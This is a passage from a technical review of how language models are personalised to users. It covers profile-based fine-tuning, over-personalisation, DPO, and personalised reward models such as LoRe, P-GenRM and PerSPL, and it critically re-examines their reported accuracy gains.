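Models found unfamiliar situations harder still. In one example, a user who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics asks about cleaning products, and the model should infer that the same values apply. With a reminder, most models scored higher on these requests than they had on stated preferences without one, but the GPT-5 models did not. It is debatable how much a developer should want this skill, because RealPref's designers chose to count the inference as correct, while a real buyer of such cosmetics may not care what is in the floor cleaner. Overgeneralisation was also the most common fault among the doubtful notes that models extracted from real chats.

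### What a training example contains

A supervised example for personalisation has four parts: the dialogue history $h$, the user profile $p$, the new request $x$ and a target reply $y$. The loss is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss with two more inputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h, p, x, y_{<t}).$$

The sum includes only the reply's tokens, so the model learns to write replies that fit a profile, not the profiles themselves. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) adds a fifth part, a list of the preferences that matter in the current situation, and trains the model both to recognise them and to reply.

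The model should learn to use whatever profile it receives. If all the training data came from Mara, who dislikes coriander, the model could reach the same low loss by ignoring her profile and never including coriander. It would then leave coriander out for every other user too. To prevent this, the developer needs examples in which the same request has different right answers for different users.

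| Profile | Request | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mara avoids coriander | A weeknight curry | A curry without coriander |
| Another user loves coriander | A weeknight curry | A curry with plenty of it |
| Empty | A weeknight curry | An ordinary curry, or a question about dislikes |
| Mara avoids coriander | An email to a landlord | An ordinary email |

A small calculation shows how much the mix of users matters. Suppose the only uncertainty in the reply is whether the curry contains coriander, and half the users in the training data avoid it. A model that ignores the profile can do no better than guess 50–50, which costs an average loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. A model that reads the profile can bring the loss to zero. If 99% of the users avoid coriander, a model that ignores the profile and almost always leaves it out has an average loss of

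$$-(0.99 \ln 0.99 + 0.01 \ln 0.01) = 0.056,$$

so reading the profile now saves only a twelfth as much. A dataset can therefore be very large and still give the model little reason to read profiles, if its users mostly want the same thing.

To see whether the model has learned the general skill, the developer has to test it on people and subjects that were absent from training. Zhao and colleagues tested it on new subjects, training Mistral 7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics and holding out the rest. The target replies were the model's own answers, written with a reminder and with the preference close to the request. They then put up to ten turns of unrelated conversation between the preference and the request, and trained the model to give the same answer without the reminder. On the unseen topics, the trained model did better than the best prompting method, which retrieved relevant passages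 from the history. The version trained with ten unrelated turns also did much better than versions trained with fewer when tested with 70 turns.

Since the untrained model had written every target reply, training added no knowledge of food or travel. It taught the model to use people's preferences by default, where before it had needed a reminder. This is encouraging for Joko's proposal because a developer might be able to teach this habit with a few thousand examples and leave the preferences in profiles that users can edit.

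It is less clear whether the profiles must come from real people. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) compared training on real people's profiles with training on profiles invented by a model. The real profiles were short summaries of people's posts on the social network Bluesky, and gpt-oss-120b wrote the reply that each person would probably like. On open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 7.27 out of 10 after training with the real profiles and 6.72 with the invented ones. Qwen3-32B scored 7.88 and 7.71, respectively.

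These gains should be discounted somewhat because gpt-oss-120b was also the judge, although its scores agreed closely with human ratings in a check. The study also didn't test an untrained model with the same profile in its prompt, so it doesn't show that training works better than prompting. The method did not improve predictions of PRISM participants' choices, which the researchers attribute to having to fit their profiles into PRISM's fixed categories.

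### Preferences that the reply should ignore

Every preference in PrefEval is relevant to the request that follows it, so a model that worked the user's preferences into every reply would do very well on the benchmark and be tiresome to use. If the preferences in training examples are also always relevant, the easiest rule that fits the examples is to use preferences in every reply.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite skill. They gave models a request and a stored preference, and asked whether the reply should ignore the preference, offer it among other suggestions, or follow it throughout. For instance, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the right answer was to ignore the preference, people chose it 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28% and GPT-5 12%. When the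 reply should have followed the preference throughout, GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time. So the models were heavily biased towards using preferences, rather than poor at judging them in general.

Instructions didn't fix this, as the models in that test already had a prompt telling them to judge whether each preference applied. When Feng and colleagues tried the prompt on known failures from a commercial assistant, the share of cases with every preference handled correctly fell from 48% to 13%. A reminder that helps a model recall preferences may well make it worse at leaving out those that don't apply.

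Over-personalisation persists in newer models. *PersonaMem-v3* (August 2026) calls it a central challenge for the leading laboratories, citing a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler form, in which the model correctly answers a factual question, such as what a balance sheet shows, and then adds unrequested advice about the user's mental health or career.

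The landlord's email example in the table above is therefore as necessary as the curry example. Its profile must include the coriander note, and its target reply must not mention it. *Recall Begets Recall* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this design, although its model selects memories rather than writing replies. Removing irrelevant memories from the training contexts lowered the model's recall of relevant ones by 4.35 percentage points, and training it to select irrelevant memories lowered recall by almost as much.

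No source establishes what share of the examples should be of this kind. A reasonable starting point is to match the share the assistant will encounter in use. In the annotation study of WildChat users, people judged only about a fifth of the stored attributes relevant to a given request, which suggests irrelevant attributes should outnumber relevant ones.

### When imitation makes a model worse

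Chat logs contain real requests followed by real replies, so they can be used as training examples without changes. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that was already instruction-tuned, to reproduce the assistant's replies in WildFeedback, the collection of WildChat conversations that contain feedback.

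| Test of Qwen3-4B | Before | After imitating logged replies |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality of replies) | 37.9 | 18.9 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (difficult requests) | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 | 51.2 |

The researchers give two reasons. Many of the replies came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which do worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and in more than half of the conversations the user had expressed some dissatisfaction. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. It was a side check on the paper's main method, a form of self-distillation that learns from the user's follow-up rather than the logged reply.

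Both causes come from the loss, which raises the probability of every target reply whether or not the user liked it. In Mara's log, the first reply is a curry with coriander and the second is the corrected version. Training on the whole conversation teaches the model to produce both, and her complaint serves only as context for the second. A developer could pair her original request with only the corrected recipe and put the coriander note in the profile. But someone would have to rewrite the reply first, because one that begins by apologising for the coriander makes no sense as a first answer. If the old model's recipe was mediocre, it is better to have a stronger model write a new one.

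Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by training Mistral on the best answers it could already give. For an up-to-date assistant, the requests and preferences in logged conversations are more valuable than the replies.

### Following imitation with comparisons

Supervised learning cannot mark a fluent but generic reply as a mistake. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second training stage with DPO. It uses PersonaChat, in which crowd workers played characters described in a few sentences, and a similar Chinese dataset.

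In the first stage, the model learns two tasks together: reading the character's description and the conversation to pick the sentence that matters for the next reply, or answering "No persona data needed", and writing the reply itself. The second stage uses preference pairs, which nobody has to label because the preferred reply is always the crowd worker's actual one and the rejected reply is one that the first-stage model wrote without seeing the description. The finished model first selects a sentence, then writes a reply with that sentence highlighted.

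The researchers measured consistency with a second model, which gives a reply +1 for each sentence of the description that it supports and −1 for each that it contradicts. With Llama 3.1 8B on PersonaChat, the full method averaged 0.909. Without the first stage it averaged 0.625, and without the second, 0.641. When the second stage used only the winning replies, with no losers to compare them with, the score fell to 0.442. This is lower than leaving the stage out, so the improvement evidently depended on the comparison.

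Human raters saw a smaller benefit. On a scale from 1 to 3, two annotators gave the full method 2.82 for consistency and the best competing way of adapting the same model 2.69. One reason may be that the automatic score rewards any mention of the character's traits. In an example the researchers present as a success, a speaker says they live in Florida, where there are lots of doctors, and the trained model answers that it loves Florida and has a dog named Pedro. Dogs had come up earlier in the conversation, but the reply is close to the forced personal reference that other researchers count as an error. The researchers also used the automatic score to decide when to stop training, which favours their method on that measure.

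The personas are assigned, so the results don't concern anybody's real preferences. The personas also describe the speaker the model plays, such as the owner of a dog called Pedro, whereas an assistant has to help the person it is talking to. The preferred responses are human chat and the rejected ones are machine-generated, so DPO may partly have trained the model to tell the two apart.

The same method of making pairs could still work for user profiles. A developer could have one model answer Mara's request twice, with and without her profile, and mark the answer written with the profile as preferred when the profile is relevant. For the landlord's email, the developer would prefer the answer that ignores the profile over one that mentions coriander. Because the same model writes both answers, they would differ mainly in how they use the profile. The labels would still be the developer's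 guesses until Mara confirmed them.

### Choosing between prompts, fine-tuning and comparisons

*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* compares the three approaches on the model Qwen3-4B. The scores measure how often the model correctly identified the user's preference. The trained versions learned from conversations in ALOE and in ALOE-Unseen, an extension in which the dialogue does not contain enough information to answer the request.

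| Method | PrefEval, passing remarks | ALOE | ALOE-Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61.9% | 70.8% | 34.7% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 68.5% | 71.3% | 45.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 73.2% | 45.8% |
| DPO | 72.2% | 78.4% | 49.6% |

On PrefEval, the reminder produced about two thirds as much improvement as fine-tuning, and comparisons added nothing further. The comparisons did help on the two ALOE tests, which resemble the training data. All the users in these tests are artificial.

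Prompting did less well when real people judged the replies. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of PRISM's participants back and showed each one first replies from four unlabelled models. Participants chose the generic model 22.0% of the time and a model with their own profile in its prompt 17.7%. They chose a model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time, and a version that also adapted to their own ratings 31.8%. Much of the profile's apparent harm came from shorter replies, because people tended to pick longer ones, but the profile still brought no visible benefit. The results may differ from PrefEval's because each PrefEval request depends on one clear preference. PRISM-X participants wrote their own requests, mostly on broad set themes such as their values or emotional wellbeing, and these need not have depended on anything in the profile.

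Putting a note about the user's preference in the prompt is the right first choice when the preference fits in a sentence and is clearly relevant to the request, as "no coriander" is to a request for a recipe. This works especially well for allergies, because the user can check the note and change it immediately. Fine-tuning makes sense when the notes are correct but the model stops applying them in long conversations or applies them in replies where they aren't relevant.

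Comparisons between replies are needed when nobody can write the target reply. Mara may not be able to say how blunt she likes criticism of her cooking, but she may know at once which of two replies she prefers. Comparisons also help when a model has to stop doing something, because DPO lowers the probability of the rejected reply. For a taste like Mara's, she or people like her have to make the choices, because a judge model given her profile can only check what the profile already contains.

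## Learning a reward for each user, and whether the data support it

Mara can compare two curry recipes in a minute, but she can't compare the thousands of replies a model writes during reinforcement learning. A personalised reward model scores them for her. The score depends on the request, the reply and the user, so the same recipe can score well for Mara and badly for her flatmate.

The simplest design is a separate reward model for each person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that this works well when each user supplies thousands of comparisons, but hardly anyone except simulated users and professional annotators supplies that many. A single model trained on everyone's comparisons has plenty of data, but it gives a response the same score for every user. Most designs combine a large part that all users share with a small part for each person.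 Sharing more adds bias, because some of what the model learns from other people is wrong for a given user, but sharing less makes the estimates noisier because they depend more on that user's few comparisons. Park and co-authors (2024) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*.

Researchers usually compare reward model designs by held-out accuracy. They test each model on preference pairs kept out of training and measure how often it picks the reply the person preferred, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

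### A profile written in words

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that turns a handful of comparisons into a written profile. Given two replies that Mara has compared, a language model predicts which she preferred and writes an explanation. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of her comparisons and keeps the explanations that best predict some of her other choices. The model then condenses them into a short description of her, and the method adds the most informative of her past comparisons as examples. Mara could read the result and correct it.

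SynthesizeMe usually has 5 to 15 comparisons per person. Ryan and colleagues tested it on choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two unnamed chatbots. With Llama 3.3 70B as an LLM judge, the full method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The examples alone did at least as well (62.0% and 57.8%), so the written description added nothing for this model, although it did help a smaller one. GPT-4o-mini also compared the descriptions with what PRISM participants had said they wanted. It found a strong match for 56% of participants, but also for 46–47% of random pairings between one person's description and another's stated wants. Many of the descriptions must therefore be fairly generic.

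The same profiles did little to improve a trained reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding them changed accuracy from 68.3% to 69.7% on Chatbot Arena and from 64.3% to 62.7% on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that such gains fall within the margin of error, and they mainly recommend the method for LLM judges. A reward model trained on everyone's choices, without profiles, beat every LLM judge they personalised.

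A fixed profile also can't capture that someone wants short answers while driving and longer ones at home. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, therefore trains a model to write a new profile for each request, derive weighted criteria from it, and score the replies against them. The model first learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for picking the reply the person chose and for covering the preferences the person stated. The last stage of training concentrates on difficult pairs.

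On the same benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version of P-GenRM reached 72.7% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled reward model. Averaging 16 evaluations based on the user's own history with eight based on similar users' histories raised these scores to 75.9% and 68.1%. When P-GenRM used only the similar users' histories, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%. The drop shows that the model relies on the history it receives, but a wrong history might mislead it more than having none. The pooled model also scores responses without writing out its reasoning, so part of P-GenRM's lead may come from the reasoning rather than from knowing the user.

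### A vector inferred from a few comparisons

Variational preference learning, or VPL (Poddar and colleagues, 2024), represents a person by a short list of numbers, $z$, in place of a description. An encoder network reads the person's comparisons, $D_u$, and produces a probability distribution over $z$, which is wide if the comparisons leave a lot of doubt. The reward model then takes $z$ as an extra input. Training minimises

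$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward that depends on $z$. The second penalises the encoder when a user's distribution over $z$ differs from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every user. When there are few comparisons, knowing $z$ barely reduces the first term, so the total loss is lowest when every user has the same distribution and the reward does not depend on $z$. The model is then a pooled reward model again, a failure known as posterior collapse.

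*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by comparing each user's distribution with a small set of preference types that all users share. A user close to one type gets a reward based mostly on that type. When the types that fit a user disagree about a pair, the method learns less from that pair. It needs no further training for a new user, and the researchers tested it with one to nine comparisons per person. Overall, it reached 61.8% on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model and 59.2% for VPL. Its confidence was also more realistic. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies on PRISM fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

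Its lead over the best competing method on new PRISM users was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from each user. Because one comparison gives very little information about a person, much of that lead probably comes from a better shared model, or from competing methods overfitting to that one choice, rather than from better knowledge of the individual.

### Shared directions with personal weights

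Another family of designs assumes that people differ mainly in how much they care about a few qualities. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u.$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is an embedding, the list of numbers, often 4,096, that a network uses to represent the request and reply. Each column of the matrix $V$ is a direction in the embedding space, and multiplying by $V$ reduces the embedding to one score per direction. All users share $V$, and each user has their own weights $w_u$, of which there may be only two.

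Suppose an embedding has just three numbers, for brevity, explanation and humour. The two columns of $V$ pick out brevity and explanation:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e(\text{short}) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e(\text{detailed}) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mara cares mostly about brevity, with weights (0.8, 0.2), and her flatmate mostly about explanation, with weights (0.2, 0.8).

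| Reply | Brevity score | Explanation score | Mara's reward | Flatmate's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short recipe | 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Detailed recipe | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

For Mara, the short recipe scores $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.7$, which is 0.9 more than the other recipe. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she should choose the short recipe 71% of the time, and her flatmate should choose it 29% of the time. A user with the average weights, (0.5, 0.5), would give both recipes 1.25 and have no preference between them.

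LoRe requires the weights to be positive and add up to one. This keeps them stable but prevents the model from representing a dislike with a negative weight. If one column stood for coriander, Mara could only push its weight towards zero, so the model would need another column for the absence of coriander. PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of weighted sum. In Lee and colleagues' tests on simulated users with very different tastes, PReF predicted the choices of known users with 94.4% accuracy but those of new users with 81.1%, well below the pooled model's 90.5%.

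In principle, the model needs few comparisons from a new user, since it has to estimate only a handful of weights. But Mara's weights will be useful only if the shared directions include the qualities on which her preferences differ from other people's.

### A starting point that adapts quickly

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose, keeps the weighted sum but changes how training finds the weights. Each user starts from common weights $w_0$ and takes one step towards their own choices:

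$$w_u = w_0 - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_u(w_0),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the loss on a small part of the user's comparisons. Training then checks how well $w_u$ predicts the rest of that user's comparisons, and adjusts $w_0$ and the shared reward functions so that the next such step will work better.

In the recipe example, suppose Mara's estimated weights start at (0.5, 0.5) and she chooses the short recipe. With a step size of 0.2, the estimate becomes (0.65, 0.35), which is part of the way towards her real weights. The predicted chance that she'll choose the short recipe again rises from 50% to 61%.

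Cai and colleagues evaluated their method on PRISM and on Reddit TLDR, in which annotators compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. For training, they used about three conversations per person from PRISM and 100 to 150 comparisons per person from Reddit TLDR (50 for new users). Most of the other methods appear to use embeddings from the first version of Skywork-Reward, an open reward model, so the fairest comparison is with the version of their method that also uses them. That version scored 64.9% on PRISM, compared with 64.4% for a pooled model. On Reddit TLDR with 100 comparisons per person, it scored 68.8% and the pooled model scored 67.8%. None of the earlier personalised methods in the study beat the pooled model on PRISM.

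Training also gives more weight to users whose choices are hard to predict, since average accuracy can hide people whom the model serves badly. Accuracy was only 37.9% for the worst-served tenth of known PRISM users, but chance alone could produce a figure that low. If every user were equally predictable, at 65%, and each had ten test comparisons (roughly half of a PRISM participant's choices), the unluckiest tenth would score about 37%. Some of these "hard-to-learn" users may have unusual tastes, but the 37.9% figure is not evidence of that.

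### When the users are simulated

Many of the largest gains were measured on PersonalLLM (Zollo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with no human users. According to *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), ten existing reward models score each reply, and each simulated user is a random set of weights on those scores. The user always prefers the reply with the higher weighted total. A setting controls how much the users vary. At one extreme, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model.

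LoRe and similar methods assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared rewards, which is exactly how PersonalLLM defines its users' rewards. Its users also never change their minds or choose carelessly. On the most varied users, Lee and colleagues' method scored 95.3%, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model. PersonalLLM is a good test of whether an algorithm can find this structure when it exists, but it can't show that Mara's preferences have the same structure.

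### Removing the personal part

The cleanest way to find out whether personal weights help is to fit them and then take them away. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, did this by splitting each user's weights in two:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

The shared weights $\bar{w}$ describe the population, and $\delta_u$ describes how one user differs from it. In the recipe example, $\bar{w}$ is (0.5, 0.5), Mara's $\delta_u$ is (0.3, −0.3), and her flatmate's is (−0.3, 0.3). Unlike in LoRe, a weight can be negative. Training penalises large values in both parts, so $\delta_u$ grows only if this improves the fit to the user's choices enough to outweigh the penalty. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives a pooled reward that is otherwise identical to the personalised one.

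The researchers applied the method to 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model reached about 67% accuracy, three percentage points more than the Skywork reward model whose embeddings it used. Setting the personal terms to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement came from learning what these annotators liked as a group.

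Removing the penalty, which could have kept $\delta_u$ from growing, made no difference. Neither did looking only at the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250. On PRISM, where the median participant had 15 comparisons in the test set, the researchers again found no reliable gain. A direction fitted to one participant predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to somebody else.

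They also tried to adapt the model to 60 new annotators. After learning $V$ and $\bar{w}$ from the other 140, they froze both and fitted only $\delta_u$.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

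Personal weights never helped, and those learned from five or ten comparisons seem to have fitted noise. The shared weights worked about as well for these new users as for the people who supplied the training data.

### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A null result is informative only if the method would have detected real differences. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known tastes, such as liking confident replies and disliking heavy formatting, and had them all judge the same 1,200 replies. A user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's on these data, but about equally accurate on PRISM and Community Alignment.

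In a harder control, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM itself. Using the real embeddings, they removed any preference users had along one chosen direction and added an artificial one, positive for half of the users and negative for the rest. With 15 comparisons per user, held-out accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it, so 15 comparisons can be enough to learn a personal preference.

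But that preference was very strong. Its size was half that of a typical difference between two replies, and the only other strength tested was eight times larger. It also lay along a single direction and applied to every subject. The control rules out the possibility that the method overlooked strong, simple differences, but it can't show how weak a preference would have to be for the method to miss it. The researchers make a similar point about weaker or differently encoded preferences. Even among the artificial users, their method matched only about half to the right direction.

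### The error behind earlier LoRe results

Bose and colleagues reported much better results for LoRe than Eldagla and colleagues could reproduce. A formatting error in the code that prepared the data explained the difference. The code stored the preferred reply as plain text and the rejected reply as a list, so the rejected reply reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could use the brackets to tell which reply was preferred, in both the training and test data.

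When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. They say that private correspondence with LoRe's developers supports this explanation. They also corrected a second mistake, in which the code used an internal part of the network as the reward model's scoring direction.

The error affects LoRe's published accuracies, but not the idea of shared directions. It probably didn't affect Cai and colleagues' comparison, since LoRe's score there, 63.0% on PRISM, is believable. However, LoRe still did poorly on the corrected Community Alignment data, with 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons and only about 61% on new ones. It had largely memorised the training data, and the extra directions increased the memorisation.

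### Why do other studies report gains?

PerSPL reports some of the best results on real people's choices. Xu and colleagues note that comparisons are scarce but replies are easy to obtain, so they try to learn from replies that nobody has rated. This is hard because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the difference between two scores for the same request. For example, a model may score two curry recipes 101 and 100, and two soup recipes 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet the rejected curry scores far above the preferred soup.

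PerSPL therefore pushes the average of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. It then uses Mara's own comparisons to estimate how likely she is to prefer a reply with a given score. Unrated replies with very high or low estimates receive a label for her, and the same reply can get a different label for her flatmate. PerSPL then retrains the model from scratch on the real and invented labels, and repeats the process.

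The table compares six studies. The third column shows how much each person contributed. The accuracies for Xu and colleagues are averages across known and new users.

| Study | Choices from | Data per person | Starting model | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 7 comparisons (median) | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | 22 comparisons (median) | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
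| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 7 comparisons (median) | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRISM | 22 comparisons (median) | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | About 6 conversations | Qwen3-0.6B | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | 150 comparisons | Qwen3-0.6B | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | About 3 conversations | Skywork V1 | 64.4% | 64.9% |
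| Cai and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | 100 comparisons | Skywork V1 | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | 100 comparisons | Skywork V2 | 63.8% | 70.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 25 comparisons | Skywork V2 | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment | 225 comparisons (median) | Skywork v0.2 | 67.0% | 67.0% |

On Reddit TLDR, PerSPL gains more than six points over its pooled model, but that pooled model is suspiciously weak. It scored 63.8% on average, slightly less than the 64.6% that the Skywork V2 reward model scored without any further training. Cai and colleagues' pooled model reached 67.8% on the same kind of split. PerSPL's score is less than three points above that, and a pooled model with the newer Skywork embeddings might narrow the gap further.

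Another comparison in the same study shows how much the details of training matter. PerSPL without its unrated replies or its centring step has the same architecture as LoRe, including the same kind of personal weights, and learns from the same comparisons, but it scored 69.5% on known Reddit TLDR users, compared with LoRe's 65.3%. That four-point difference is larger than most of the gains from personalisation in the table.

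The Chatbot Arena result covers 38 of the site's most active users and 571 test comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is about 16 more correct predictions, which is encouraging, but another sample could easily reverse it. Accuracies on Chatbot Arena are far higher here than in the studies by Ryan and colleagues and the P-GenRM team because those studies used a benchmark limited to pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed. This filter was meant to find matters of taste, but it also selects pairs in which neither reply is clearly better, and a person's choice in such pairs may be close to random.

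The starting model also affects the score. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' personalised model scored lower than Cai and colleagues' pooled one, probably because it started from a much smaller network. The two studies split the data differently, so we can't tell exactly how much the starting model contributed, but a developer may gain more from a better base model than from any of these designs.

Only two of the six studies compare a trained reward model with a nearly identical version that lacks the personal information. Ryan and colleagues trained the same model with and without profiles, and Eldagla and colleagues set the personal terms to zero. Neither found a reliable gain. In the other four, the personalised and pooled models also differ in how they were trained, so a better shared model could account for some or all of the improvement. For instance, PerSPL's unrated replies might also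 have helped a pooled model. The apparent conflict on PRISM is also small, since Cai and colleagues' gain was only half a point.

### How much room is there for personalisation?

Dong and colleagues suggest measuring how much room a dataset leaves for personalisation before trying to personalise on it. They define this room as the gap between how well a pooled reward can predict people's choices and how consistently people make those choices. If everyone agrees, the pooled reward is already right. If people often contradict themselves, even a perfect model of each person will be wrong much of the time.

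If a person picks the reply they really prefer with the same probability $p$ in every pair, they will give the same answer to a repeated pair with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they repeat themselves 75% of the time, $p$ is about 0.85, so a reward model's expected accuracy in predicting their choices can't exceed about 85%. Reddit TLDR doesn't include enough repeated judgments to calculate this limit. Dong and colleagues guess that human consistency rarely exceeds 0.9.

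They applied this framework to three datasets. Two of them, PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, have artificial users. The version of PersonalLLM they used has eight users, and P-SOUPS gives its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The third dataset covers the five most active annotators from Reddit TLDR.

| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with at least 30% dissenting | Agreement of each user with the majority |
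|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TLDR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, where the methods differed by up to 36%. It also helped the PersonalLLM user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, for whom the pooled model worked badly. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new PersonalLLM user, a method trained to adapt to new users performed almost as well as a model trained on all of that user's data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than pooling.

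On Reddit TLDR, the only one of the three datasets with real people, nearly all the methods did equally well, including the pooled one. Personalisation probably failed to help because these annotators mostly agreed about what makes a good summary, and much of their disagreement was inconsistency. Lack of data is a less likely explanation, since the dataset has about 179,000 judgments from just five people.

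The framework also helps explain why Cai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found gains on Reddit TLDR with only 100 comparisons per person. They trained on 20 people at a time, so their pooled models were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. With so little data, any method that prevents memorisation can improve accuracy, whether or not it learns anything about individuals.

Personalised training can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that was good at both and trained it further on individual users' choices. After training on the two artificial datasets, its performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%, while after training on Reddit TLDR it hardly changed. They call this loss a "personalization tax". Some of it may come from training on a narrow set of artificial preferences rather than from personalisation itself,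 since the comparison is with the model before any further training. Still, a reward model trained on Mara's taste in recipes may have become worse at detecting unsafe ones.

### Little difference, little data or the wrong representation?

No method can find stable differences between people if their choices barely contain any. This seems the most likely explanation for the results on Reddit TLDR, where five people judged tens of thousands of summaries. It is less convincing for PRISM, whose participants disagreed even when they had asked practically the same question. But people who choose at random also disagree, so researchers need to show the same people the same pairs again to tell stable preferences from random choices. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment provides a proper measure of how consistently people repeat their choices.

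Too little data is a better explanation for PRISM, where each person made a small number of choices about several unrelated subjects. Weaker preferences take more data to detect. It takes about 11 relevant comparisons to distinguish someone who picks the shorter reply 80% of the time from someone who is indifferent, and about 100 if they pick it 60% of the time. Community Alignment's heaviest contributors made enough comparisons to reveal a moderate preference for short replies, provided that the pairs differed in length. Personal weights didn't help even for them, so too little data is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, at least for broad tastes.

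Even 225 comparisons provide little evidence about a narrow taste. If coriander matters in one comparison out of 50, Mara's record will contain four or five relevant choices. If the pooled model already gets half of those right, perfect knowledge of her taste would raise her overall accuracy by only one percentage point. A gain that small would go undetected in most of these experiments, even though it would spare her every curry she would dislike for its coriander. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether personalisation is worthwhile for preferences that seldom matter but are important when they do.

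The representation may also be wrong. Eldagla and colleagues used frozen embeddings from a reward model built to judge general quality, whose developers had no reason to preserve details on which people differ. Their formula also gives each user the same weights for all subjects. If Mara likes short recipes but long explanations of her mortgage, her choices push the same weight in opposite directions and may cancel out. P-GenRM can handle this because it writes new criteria for each request, and its gains on PRISM are larger than Cai and colleagues'. A version of P-GenRM with identical training but no user history would show how much of the gain comes from that history.

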